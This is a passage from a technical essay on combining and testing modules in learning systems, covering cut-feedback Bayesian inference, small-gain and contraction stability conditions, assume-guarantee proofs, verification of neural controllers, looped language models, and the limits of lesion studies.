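Influence now runs only from module 1 to module 2. Module 2 receives the whole range of plausible values for θ₁, so it accounts for module 1's uncertainty, which it couldn't do if it received a single best guess.

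This guarantees that module 1 produces the same estimates inside the system as it does alone, so tests of those estimates in isolation remain valid whatever anyone connects downstream. Module 2 has no such guarantee, since it still depends on module 1.

### A thousand biased measurements

An example from a 2009 paper by Liu, Bayarri and Berger, which Jacob and colleagues reuse, shows how much harm feedback can do. The aim is to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0 and whose prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Module 1 has 100 unbiased observations, which average 0. Module 2 has 1,000 more, which average 1 and might come from a faulty instrument that reads too high. Each observation in both modules has a variance of 1. The model allows for a bias in Module 2, but the prior on that bias has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). The true bias is 1,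 ten times that standard deviation.

To combine normal distributions, we can weight each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and the unbiased average has a precision of 100. The biased average would have a variance of 0.001 if the instrument were sound, but the uncertainty about the bias adds 0.01, so its precision is 1/0.011, or 90.9. The full model's estimate is

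(1 × 0 + 100 × 0 + 90.9 × 1) / (1 + 100 + 90.9) ≈ 0.47,

with a standard deviation of 1/√191.9, or 0.07. The cut model drops the last term from the top and the bottom, which gives an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√101, or 0.10.

The full model's estimate is further from the truth and has a smaller standard deviation. The true value is more than six of those standard deviations away. More data from the faulty instrument wouldn't help. With a million biased observations, the estimate would be 0.50.

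Now suppose the instrument is only slightly off and the 1,000 observations average 0.05. The full model gives about 0.02, still with a standard deviation of 0.07. The cut model gives 0, which is exactly right, but only because the 100 unbiased observations happen to average 0. Their average would normally be off by about 0.1. If we repeated the study many times with a bias of 0.05, the typical (root-mean-square) error would be about 0.10 for the cut model and 0.06 for the full model, so feedback improves accuracy here. The two models are equally accurate at a bias of about 0.17, and beyond that feedback reduces accuracy.

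The break-even point is higher when module 1 can learn less without help. If it had only five unbiased observations, feedback from even a fairly unreliable module would improve its accuracy, up to a bias of about 0.4.

### Better predictions from worse estimates

In practice nobody knows the bias, so analysts need another way to choose. Jacob and colleagues propose comparing predictions. They add up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to each observation before learning from it, so a higher score is better. In their simulated data, where the two averages were 0.06 and 1.04, module 1 alone scored −144.5 on its own observations and the full model scored −165.0. This means that module 1 alone assigned those observations about 800 million times as much probability as the full model did. Even the prior, without any updating on the data, scored better than the full model,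 at −151.4.

On the biased observations, by contrast, the full model beat the cut model by about 20 points. The rounded example shows why. The biased data reveal only the sum of the quantity and the bias, which is 1. The full model estimates 0.47 for the quantity and 0.48 for the bias, which are both badly wrong but add up to 0.95. The cut model estimates 0 and 0.91, so its total of 0.91 is further from 1.

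Jacob and colleagues explain this as a change in what θ₁ means. In module 1, θ₁ is the average that the module's own observations scatter around, but in the full model it becomes whatever number helps to account for both data sets. This is a serious drawback for engineers who want the signals between modules to keep a fixed meaning. Jacob and colleagues suggest first choosing the distribution for θ₁ that best predicts module 1's data, then comparing the models that keep that distribution by how well they predict module 2's data. In this example, the rule selects the cut model.

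A study of cervical cancer in 13 countries shows the same problem with real data. One module uses surveys to estimate how many women in each country carry a high-risk virus, HPV. The other uses those infection rates to predict cancer cases, with a formula that doesn't fit well. The full model scored 109 points better than the cut model at predicting the cancer data. But it moved some countries' infection rates away from the survey estimates, and it scored ten points worse on the survey data than the survey module alone. Engineers who judged this system only by its final output, the cancer predictions, would have chosen the version with the distorted infection rates.

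Another example is estimating the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. One module estimates how likely each person was to get the treatment, and the other uses those estimates to calculate the effect. In simulated data where the treatment had no effect, the cut model's estimate was close to zero. The full model's estimate was below zero because the outcomes had influenced its estimates of who was likely to be treated.

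### Letting some of the feedback through

Cutting all the feedback from module 2 is drastic if that module is only slightly wrong. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) review several alternatives in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*. One is to check for conflict first, and cut the feedback only if module 2's data change the estimate of θ₁ much more than they should when the model is right.

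In the biased-data example, a simple version of this check compares the two averages. If the model's assumptions were right, the averages would typically differ by about √(0.010 + 0.011), or 0.14. Any reasonable check would detect a difference of 1, which is seven times as large. But a bias of 0.2 is only 1.4 times the typical difference, so the check would usually miss it, even though a bias of that size is already large enough for feedback to do harm.

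Carmona and Nicholls (2020) proposed another alternative, *semi-modular inference*, which lets part of the feedback through. When estimating θ₁, the analyst raises module 2's likelihood, its probability for the data, to a power γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives the cut model, and setting it to 1 gives the full model. A similar setting might help a robot's modules. In the camera example, raising the neighbour's probabilities to the power 0.2 would give "cup" a probability of about 0.37 instead of 0.015. Choosing γ is difficult, and Nott and colleagues doubt that any one method will be best for every problem.

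Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, proved that the choice involves a trade-off when the misspecification is mild. The cut model has less bias and the full model has less variance. They then proposed a mixture of the two posteriors. For a single quantity, the weight on the full model is

w = min{1, (v_cut − v_full) / (m_cut − m_full)²},

where v is each posterior's variance and m its mean. The numerator is the precision to be gained from feedback, measured as a reduction in variance, and the denominator is a rough sign of how much bias would come with it. Applied to the biased-data example, the formula gives these results:

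| True bias | Cut estimate | Full estimate | Weight on full model | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The formula allows all the feedback when the two models nearly agree and almost none when they are far apart. Frazier and Nott tested the mixture on simulated data with 100 groups of measurements, including one outlying group that became less extreme as the groups got larger. With five measurements per group, the full model's expected squared error for the outlying group was more than 800 times the cut model's, and the mixture gave the full model no weight. With 20 per group, the full model was slightly better than the cut model, and the mixture was better than both. The mixture was best or tied for best at every group size they tried.

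They also proved that, in large samples and under certain conditions, the mixture is on average at least as accurate as the cut model. The conditions are easier to meet when the model has many parameters. Models whose modules share only one quantity, such as the biased-data example, can't meet them, but the mixture usually did better than the cut model in simulations of that kind too.

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but when module 2 is mildly misspecified, only the cut model's intervals for the shared quantity reliably do. Someone who needs a trustworthy margin of error may therefore prefer the cut model even when the mixture has a smaller average error.

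Even with the same modules and data, the best amount of feedback can depend on the question. Frazier and Nott analysed data on whether early Mesopotamian cities grew by farming more land less intensively. When they chose the weight on the full model to suit the effect of a site's size on how heavily people manured the fields, the formula cut the feedback completely. When they chose it to suit the differences between individual sites, the weight ranged from 0.2 to 1.

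Recently, researchers have mostly extended partial cutting to new kinds of model or looked for better ways to set its strength. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the strength of the feedback as a learning rate and applies Bayesian inference to this rate too. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) covers models in which some parts have no fixed formula, and cites results showing that partial cuts are optimal when misspecification is mild. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends partial cutting to copula models, which separate the description of each variable from the description of how the variables depend on each other.

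*Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) is more relevant to teams that work separately. In the cut formula, module 1's data appear only through its posterior for θ₁, so module 2's team can use that posterior without seeing the original data, which may be confidential. With the full model, module 1's team would have to revise its results whenever module 2's data or assumptions changed.

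### Deciding which module to isolate

Cutting feedback is safest for a module that has plenty of good data of its own and a neighbour whose errors are large or hard to detect. SERKET's motion module came close to fitting this description. It was 98% accurate alone, so feedback from the object module could have raised its accuracy by at most two percentage points. With that feedback cut, the object module could still have used the motion categories. Cutting the motion module's input to the object module would have been a mistake, because the object module was only 72% accurate alone and had much more to gain.

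In the biased-data example, if the bias is about as small as the model assumes, the 1,000 biased observations contain as much information about the quantity as 91 unbiased ones. The cut model discards all of that information when estimating the quantity. It also can't correct module 1, so if the supposedly unbiased instrument were the faulty one, the cut model would keep its error and pass it on to module 2.

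Someone therefore has to decide which module to trust more, and in drug research or epidemiology there is often a good scientific reason for the choice. The choice is harder for the learned modules of a general AI system. A vision module may be more reliable than a language module in daylight and less reliable in fog, so a permanent cut in either direction would sometimes protect the less reliable module. The strength of the connection would have to change with the situation, and whatever sets that strength would be another component to specify and test.

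Modules are harder to define when there are more than two. Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, call a module self-contained if it includes everything needed to infer its own unknowns from its own data. Two such modules can overlap, because both may need the same variable. The analyst ranks the modules by priority, and the method splits the model step by step so that a suspect module can't influence the ones it shouldn't affect. Of all the distributions that block this feedback, Liu and Goudie construct the one closest to the full model, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

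Their method assumes that the model's arrows, which run from causes to effects, never form a loop. Information can still travel both ways along an arrow during learning, because an effect is evidence about its cause. But if modules A and B change each other, designers first have to turn the loop into a sequence of time steps, as in the hippocampus model. Cutting the feedback from B to A would then remove part of how the system works.

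## What can be guaranteed when modules are connected in loops

If designers keep the loop between two modules, they need some way to predict what the pair will do once it is connected. Take two very simple modules, each with a single number as its state. The first has state x and an outside input u, the second has state y, and each receives the other's state multiplied by a strength w:

x′ = −x + wy + u, y′ = −y + wx.

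Here x′ and y′ are rates of change. When the first unit runs alone, with y held at 0, x settles at u. The second unit alone returns to 0 from any starting value. Both units are stable, and w does not affect either test.

The connected pair can settle only where both rates of change are zero, which means y = wx and x = u/(1 − w²). If the designer reverses the sign of one link, so that the second unit receives −wx, the settling point becomes x = u/(1 + w²).

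| Strength w | x alone | x with both links positive | x with one link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | u | 1.33u | 0.80u |
| 0.9 | u | 5.3u | 0.55u |
| 1.5 | u | runs away | 0.31u |

With positive links at w = 0.9, a disturbance to the pair fades with a time constant of up to 10, compared with 1 for either unit alone. At w = 1.5 the disturbance grows, and x doubles about every 1.4 time units. If the sign of one link is reversed, the pair is stable at every link strength, because a rise in x pushes y down and the fall in y pulls x back.

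Testing the units separately showed none of this. Even when the pair is stable, x settles at a value that the isolated test didn't predict, so a guarantee of stability is much weaker than what separate testing would guarantee.

### The small-gain condition

The tester could learn more by holding y at several values instead of only at 0. Each increase of 1 in y raises the level at which x settles by w, so the unit has a *gain* of w. The second unit has the same gain. A signal that travels once around the loop therefore comes back multiplied by w², and after many trips the total is

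1 + w² + w⁴ + … = 1/(1 − w²),

provided that w² is less than 1. If w² is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

This is a simple case of the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966 and which also covers nonlinear systems. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. A loop of two stable systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ is stable if γ₁γ₂ < 1.

A modular project could use such a rule. Each team measures one number on its own module, and whoever connects the modules multiplies the numbers. One link can be strong if the other is weak enough. For example, gains of 10 and 0.05 have a product of only 0.5. The modules therefore don't have to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

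However, the rule does not account for the signs of the links. With one link reversed and w = 1.5, the product is 2.25, so the pair fails the condition even though it is stable. Modules with high gains will often fail, though the loop they form may still be safe. Edelman's reentry, in which excitatory populations stimulate each other, is a loop with two positive links, so if the gains are high, something else, such as inhibition, has to keep the activity from running away.

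### Contraction

Contraction theory, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out in 1998, can make use of the signs. Imagine two copies of the same system that start in different states, a and b, and then receive identical inputs. The system is *contracting* if the distance between the copies always shrinks at least exponentially:

|a(t) − b(t)| ≤ K e^(−λt) |a(0) − b(0)|,

where K is a constant and λ is the rate. If two copies of the first unit start 10 apart, they are 0.07 apart after five time units, whatever u did in the meantime. This is convenient for testing, because a contracting module's behaviour soon depends only on its inputs and hardly at all on its starting state.

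For the connected pair, let p be the difference between the two copies in x and q the difference in y. The squared distance is D = p² + q². With both links positive, it changes at the rate

D′ = −2D + 4wpq.

Since 2pq is never more than D, the distance is certain to shrink if w is below 1. If one link is reversed, the links contribute +2wpq and −2wpq, which cancel and leave D′ = −2D. The copies then approach each other as fast as two copies of a single unit would, however strong the links are.

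The same cancellation works between modules with many units, if every linear connection from one module to another is matched by a return connection of equal strength and opposite sign. A one-way chain of contracting modules is also contracting, under mild conditions, because later modules can't disturb the first, and once the first has settled, it acts as an ordinary input to the second. A group that follows these rules is itself a contracting module, so designers can connect groups into larger groups, much as Hora did with his subassemblies.

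The cancellation depends on signals arriving without delay. If w = 1.5 and each link has a delay of more than about 0.65 time units, the pair with the reversed link oscillates more and more widely, like the temperature of a shower that responds late to the tap. The small-gain condition guarantees stability for any delay, because delaying a signal doesn't magnify it. Real modules always have some delay, and recent work such as *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) includes it in the stability conditions.

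In general, a module that is unstable alone may still be usable, just as a broom that would fall over on its own can be balanced on a hand. But for a certain kind of recurrent network, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves that if the whole network is contracting in a particular strong sense, then so is each of its subnetworks, taken together with any direct link from its output to its own input. For these networks, testing a module alone can rule it out, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that the whole will be stable.

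### A network of stable networks

In *RNNs of RNNs*, Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) used contraction to build a trainable system out of recurrent neural networks (RNNs). They thought the brain had too much feedback between areas to assume near-decomposability, so they looked for connections that could be strong and still keep the whole network stable.

Training usually changes connections freely, which could destroy the balance between a link and its counterpart. Kozachkov and colleagues avoided this by calculating the links from other numbers:

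Lᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ − Mᵢ⁻¹ Bⱼᵢᵀ Mⱼ.

Lᵢⱼ holds the strengths of the links from network j to network i, and Mᵢ defines distance inside network i. Training can set B to any values, and the links will still satisfy the rule. For example, if each network is a single unit and distance has its ordinary meaning, then B₁₂ = 0.7 and B₂₁ = 0.2 give links of 0.5 and −0.5.

In their best design, they randomly generated subnetworks of 32 units with very few internal connections, kept those that met a condition for contraction, and never trained them. They trained only the links between the subnetworks and the input and output layers. The system received an image one pixel at a time and had to classify it after the last pixel, so it had to retain information over a long sequence. This was a sensible test because a contracting system forgets its starting state and might forget its early inputs too.

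With 16 subnetworks, the system classified up to 96.94% of handwritten digits correctly when the pixels came in a fixed scrambled order. On small colour photographs it reached 65.72%, a record at the time for recurrent networks with a stability guarantee. S4, a model without such a guarantee, reached 98.7% on the digits and 91.13% on the photographs, but it had about 60 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the guarantee.

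In one control experiment with 24 subnetworks, the links were trained without the constraint, and accuracy on the scrambled digits fell from 96.7% to 47.0%. So the constraint helped with learning as well as providing the guarantee, at least in this design.

A single random subnetwork scored 37.1% at recognising digits, and two connected ones scored 89.1%. Nobody had specified what either of the two should do. Each can still be tested separately for stability, by checking that it is contracting, but this test does not show what the subnetwork will contribute to the task.

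A later paper, *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (2023), applies the analysis to a global workspace, in which networks communicate through one shared space instead of through separate links to each other.

### Proving modules correct on assumptions about their neighbours

Software engineers often want to guarantee a more specific property than stability, for example that a program never sends the same payment twice. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each module meets its guarantee as long as the rest of the system satisfies an assumption. They then prove that the other modules satisfy that assumption.

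An assumption about a neighbouring module can be much simpler than the module itself. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and another subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from 12 and 8, they reach 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. Suppose a programmer rewrites the first process to copy b and then subtract the copy. This could go wrong if b changed between the two steps. But proving that the new version works requires assuming only that b doesn't change while a is larger than b, and the second process satisfies this because it acts only when b is larger.

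This can avoid the problem of stubs in a loop, because a proof covers every neighbouring module that meets the assumption, including ones nobody has written yet.

In a loop, each module's guarantee may be the other's assumption. Suppose module 1 guarantees M₁ whenever M₂ holds, and module 2 guarantees M₂ whenever M₁ holds. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that it is unsound to conclude from this that both guarantees hold. Abadi and Lamport show why with two small processes, one that repeatedly copies d into c and another that repeatedly copies c into d, where both variables start at 0.

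Suppose the guarantees are that c and d will each eventually equal 1. Each process would meet its guarantee if the other did, because it would copy the other's 1. But both variables stay at 0 forever, because neither process writes a 1 until the other has, so the tempting rule gives the wrong result here.

Now suppose the guarantees are that c is always 0 and that d is always 0. This time the conclusion is true, although the reasoning looks just as circular. If either guarantee ever failed, there would be a first failure. The process responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, and the proof for each process rules that out.

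*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) had presented a method of this kind for processes that communicate only by sending messages. It specifies each process by a pair of assertions, similar to the conditions programmers state for the start and end of an ordinary program. The rules in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) use induction on the number of messages sent. If nothing has gone wrong after n messages, no process can go wrong with message n + 1.

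Abadi and Lamport express the repair as a requirement that M remain true at least one step longer than E. In the example, both variables start at 0. If both have been 0 up to step n, each process keeps its own variable at 0 for step n + 1, so both stay at 0 forever. This argument works for *safety properties*, which can fail only at a particular moment. It doesn't work for a guarantee that something will eventually happen, because there is no first moment of failure to rule out. For that, engineers need a separate argument that the system makes progress.

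The two-unit example fits the same pattern. Let w = 0.5 and u = 1, and start both units at 0. As long as y stays below 0.7, x can't rise above 0.5 × 0.7 + 1 = 1.35. As long as x stays below 1.35, y can't rise above 0.675, which is within its assumed limit. Neither unit can be the first to break its bound, so both bounds hold forever. At w = 1.5, any limit assumed for y leads to a higher one after one trip around the loop, so no pair of bounds works. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops this connection in general. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from rest, and engineers prove stability by showing that its value keeps falling.

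These proofs take work. Lamport, whose essay *Composition* is subtitled "A Way to Make Proofs Harder", doubted that dividing them up is often worthwhile.

### What engineers have verified with neural networks

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide a safety proof into two parts. If N is a neural network, S the ordinary software around it and W a model of the physical world, they prove

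ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

Φ is the safety property of the whole system, and ψ is a specification for the network. An automatic solver checks that the network meets ψ. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments, then confirms that the system would satisfy Φ with any controller that meets ψ.

One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. If the wind changes by no more than 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car should never leave the road. The network receives the current sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Its specification is that, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

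|output + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

For a current reading of 1 and a previous one of 0.4, the network's output must be between −2.85 and −0.35. This is a separate specification, because it doesn't mention the wind, the road or the sensor's error. Engineers can replace the network with any other that meets the specification. But to find it, they had to start from the safety of the whole system and work out what had to be true of the network for the proof to hold.

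The other example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of a drug. Its network has about 9,000 parameters, with five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output, the dose. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the modelled drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. The specification requires that the present concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within the limit, and the proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The theorem prover accepts the solver's result about the network without checking it.

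Even a guarantee that holds forever covers only the stated property. A network that always gave a dose of zero would meet this specification but leave the patient untreated.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, used a small-gain condition to verify groups of vehicles, drones and electrical inverters. In a line of cars, each driver may recover smoothly from a small disturbance while passing a larger one to the car behind, so the stability of each car alone isn't enough. They gave each car i a function Vᵢ that measures its distance from steady driving, and required

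Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(now) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum covers the car and its neighbours, dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and ψ is here just a constant. For each car, the gains γᵢⱼ must add up to less than 1. If they are 0.5 for the car itself and 0.4 for the one in front, and both are at most 10 from steady driving, the next value is at most 9 without a disturbance. A solver can check the condition for one car and its neighbours at a time.

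The controllers and the functions Vᵢ were networks with three layers and 64 units per hidden layer. Training and verification took about 1,108 seconds for a line of 50 cars, while the version that handled each car separately had not finished after four hours. The 50-car line took no longer than a 10-car line because one proof can cover all cars in equivalent positions. Modules for vision, language and planning are not interchangeable, so a general AI system would save much less time this way.

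Zhou and colleagues also reused proofs when they added new cars to a verified group, which cut the time to check five extra cars from 236 seconds to 61. The proofs can be reused only if the new cars don't affect the old ones, so the connection is again one-way.

Solvers can handle only networks of modest size, and a network that interprets camera images is hard to specify. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a table of its measured errors. For each true position of an aircraft on a taxiway, the table gives the probability of each estimate the network might produce. They combined the table with models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line. The size of the network doesn't matter,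 because they don't analyse its internals.

The table is a stub that makes mistakes at random, and its accuracy depends on the data used to build it. The network, TaxiNet, judged the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues made separate tables for different lighting. The method also assumes that errors are independent of each other, given the aircraft's position and the lighting. With an error rate of 8.75%, three independent mistakes in a row happen about 0.07% of the time. If the same patch of glare causes all three, they could be over 100 times as common.

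*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes contracts of this kind for systems that contain large general-purpose models. A perception component would guarantee a limit on its errors, and a planning component would guarantee safe plans as long as the errors stay within that limit. This is a research agenda, and the completed proofs concern much smaller networks.

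Specifying what a module should do may turn out to be harder than dealing with the size of the networks. Heading and drug concentration have correct values that engineers can compare with a network's estimates. But nobody has a full specification of "understands the scene", so there is no equivalent property to prove about a module with that job. Engineers can still prove narrower properties, such as a limit on how fast a robot moves near people, and these may be worth having even if the rest of the module's behaviour is unspecified.

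### Language models that reuse their layers

Part of the problem also arises in language models that are looped transformers, such as Huginn-0125, because the output of the last layer in the repeated block affects the first layer on the next pass. If F is one pass through the block, x is the text so far and zᵣ is the model's internal state after r passes, then zᵣ₊₁ = F(zᵣ; x). The state has reached a *fixed point* when another pass leaves it unchanged.

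Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops on school mathematics problems. Three of them, including Huginn, quickly settled close to fixed points for most tokens, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer kept doing the same thing on every pass. Ouro's layers changed their behaviour once it ran for more loops than it had in training, so findings about one of its layers on the fourth pass may no longer hold by the fiftieth.

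Developers have found conditions much like those for the two units. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write each pass as

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Be + R(hₜ, e),

where h is the state, e is the input text in numerical form, A and B are learned tables of numbers, and R is everything nonlinear. If R were absent, the state would settle when the spectral radius of A, roughly the factor by which repeated passes multiply the state in the long run, was below 1. In their experiments, training runs that failed had learned a value of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below it. They then designed a model, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, in which the value can't reach 1. Blayney and colleagues varied this factor directly in a small model. At 0.25 the model behaved consistently far beyond the 16 loops it had experienced in training, but at 1.0 its state kept growing and its predictions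 got worse.

This is good evidence but not a guarantee, because the analysis leaves out R, which contains the transformer layers. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives a condition that includes them. It uses the largest factor by which the layers can magnify a difference between two states. If that factor multiplied by a scaling factor is below 1, the loop is a contraction with exactly one fixed point.

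A fixed point also makes some parts replaceable. A looped model normally stores notes from every pass over each token and uses them to process later tokens. If the state has settled, the notes from the last pass should be enough. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, report that using only those notes hardly affects Huginn's score on mathematics problems but ruins Ouro's. In one of their own models, trained with a fixed number of loops, it reduced the score from 50.6 to 21.2. They prove that this shortcut makes no difference in the limit if the notes settle and the update for the current token is a contraction. This is another case of the one-way chain, because earlier tokens affect later ones but never the reverse.

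Huang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the loop's final state, then used it in place of the loop to process the prompt. This made prompt processing up to 1.79 times faster but lowered average test scores by 1.0 to 4.5 points. The network had a clear specification, which was to match the loop's final state. However, a network that met it perfectly would also reproduce any errors the loop made in processing the prompt.

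Researchers disagree about whether a looped model's state should settle to a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* proposes models that keep looping until the state has almost stopped changing, while other developers use a small, set number of loops and don't aim for a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues think it is unclear whether settling helps a model reason or restricts it. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), looped models do worse than ordinary ones in most recent comparisons that use the same amount of computation.

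## What lesions and ablations can show when parts interact

The engineers in these proofs knew what their modules were because they had built them. A brain or a trained network comes already assembled, so to find out what a part does, researchers often remove or silence it and see what stops working. They call this ablation, or lesioning when the part is in a brain.

### From damage to function

Brenda Milner and her colleagues studied a patient known as H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for forming new memories. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, the main strength of this kind of argument is that it is causal, whereas a recording could only show that the hippocampus is active while people memorise things. But nobody assigns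 brain damage at random, so an earlier illness might explain part of a patient's deficit.

Tasks are also hard to compare because they differ in difficulty. Suppose a stroke patient can name 90% of tools but only 40% of animals. The damaged area might have held knowledge about animals, or animals might be harder to name, so that any damage would affect them first. Suppose a second patient, with damage elsewhere, can name 90% of animals but only 40% of tools. Difficulty can't explain both results, because animals can't be both harder and easier to name than tools. In a *double dissociation* like this one, damage to one part impairs function A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. Neuropsychologists have often treated this pattern as nearly conclusive evidence of separate modules.

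Even when damage to a site causes a symptom, the symptom doesn't prove that the site is damaged. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* gives the example of Broca's area. Damage there causes difficulty in producing speech, and some researchers assumed that anyone with this difficulty must have damage there. But if a function depends on several sites, the symptom shows only that at least one of them has been affected. For the same reason, a surgeon who spares one speech site can still harm a patient's speech by removing another.

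### Effects far from the damage

Even the forward inference assumes that the undamaged components go on working as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this assumption locality. The two-unit loop from the previous section violates it. With two positive links of strength 0.9, removing the second unit reduces the first unit's activity by about four-fifths, although the first is undamaged. If one link is made negative, the same removal nearly doubles the first unit's activity.

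One of Farah's examples was patients who lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of tools. This looks like damage to a module for living things. Farah's alternative was a network with one store for what things look like and another for what they do, each supporting the other. People know living things mostly by their looks, so damage to the visual store affects knowledge of living things more than knowledge of tools. In the network, this damage also impaired knowledge of what living things do, although the store for that knowledge was intact, because that store relied on signals from the visual one. This doesn't prove that the brain works the same way, but it explains the patients' deficits at least as well as a module for living things would.

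In 1995 David Plaut produced a full double dissociation in a single network. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network learned to go from a word's spelling to its meaning through feedforward and recurrent connections. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feedforward ones. Damaging the feedforward connections mainly impaired the network's performance on abstract words, while damaging the recurrent connections mainly impaired its performance on concrete words. By the usual reasoning, this result would imply separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but the network had no such modules.

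The double dissociation still seems to have been evidence of some kind of division, because the network did have two sets of connections doing different work. But a researcher who saw only the deficits would have described that division wrongly. Random damage to either set could also occasionally produce either deficit, which is a problem for a field that often relies on single patients.

Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that chance alone can produce a double dissociation. Suppose damage to a network with one mechanism affects two tasks equally on average, but the gap between the two scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 cases, about 23 will score more than 20 points worse on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. If researchers publish only these striking cases, they will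 have a double dissociation. Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, and that each case has to be judged along with other evidence.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to connected areas of the cortex and thalamus in a network with realistic wiring. They calculated how much activity each remaining area lost, then applied the standard inferences to the results. All of these inferences, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues, 2009) reports similar simulations based on a map of human brain connections, and describes the effects of real lesions as depending "sensitively, often unpredictably" on their location.

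Sometimes a second lesion reverses the effect of the first. A cat that loses the visual cortex on one side stops turning towards things on the opposite side. Removing part of the midbrain on the other side can bring the behaviour back, apparently because that part had been suppressing its partner. Anyone who saw only the second operation might wrongly conclude that the removed part's function was to prevent cats from turning towards things. In a small model of this behaviour, though, Young and colleagues could work out which structures contributed to it once they combined the lesion results with knowledge of the connections.

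### Removing transistors from a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether it could still start each game.

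Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped only one or two. Some were necessary for only one game. No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a naive researcher might infer that one is if removing it stopped only that game. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game that doesn't need that operation while starting up will start without that transistor.

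Lesions can suggest modules that don't exist, as in Plaut's network, which produced a double dissociation without a module for each kind of word. They can also fail to reveal real modules, as they did in the chip, whose modules have specifications that students learn from textbooks.

The experiment was an unfavorable test of the lesion method in some ways. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, so a transistor that mattered only later in a game would have seemed useless. Jonas and Kording also thought that removing a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. They thought the lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had run a program that repeated one arithmetic operation. An engineer can write such a program for a chip, but finding a task that uses only one function of a brain is very difficult.

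### Silencing a returning signal

Experiments on vision come closer to this ideal, because researchers can choose some pictures that should need feedback and others that shouldn't. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, a single feedforward sweep through the visual areas is largely enough for ordinary recognition, but recognising a partly hidden object seems to need further processing. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* links recurrent signals to ambiguous and complex scenes.

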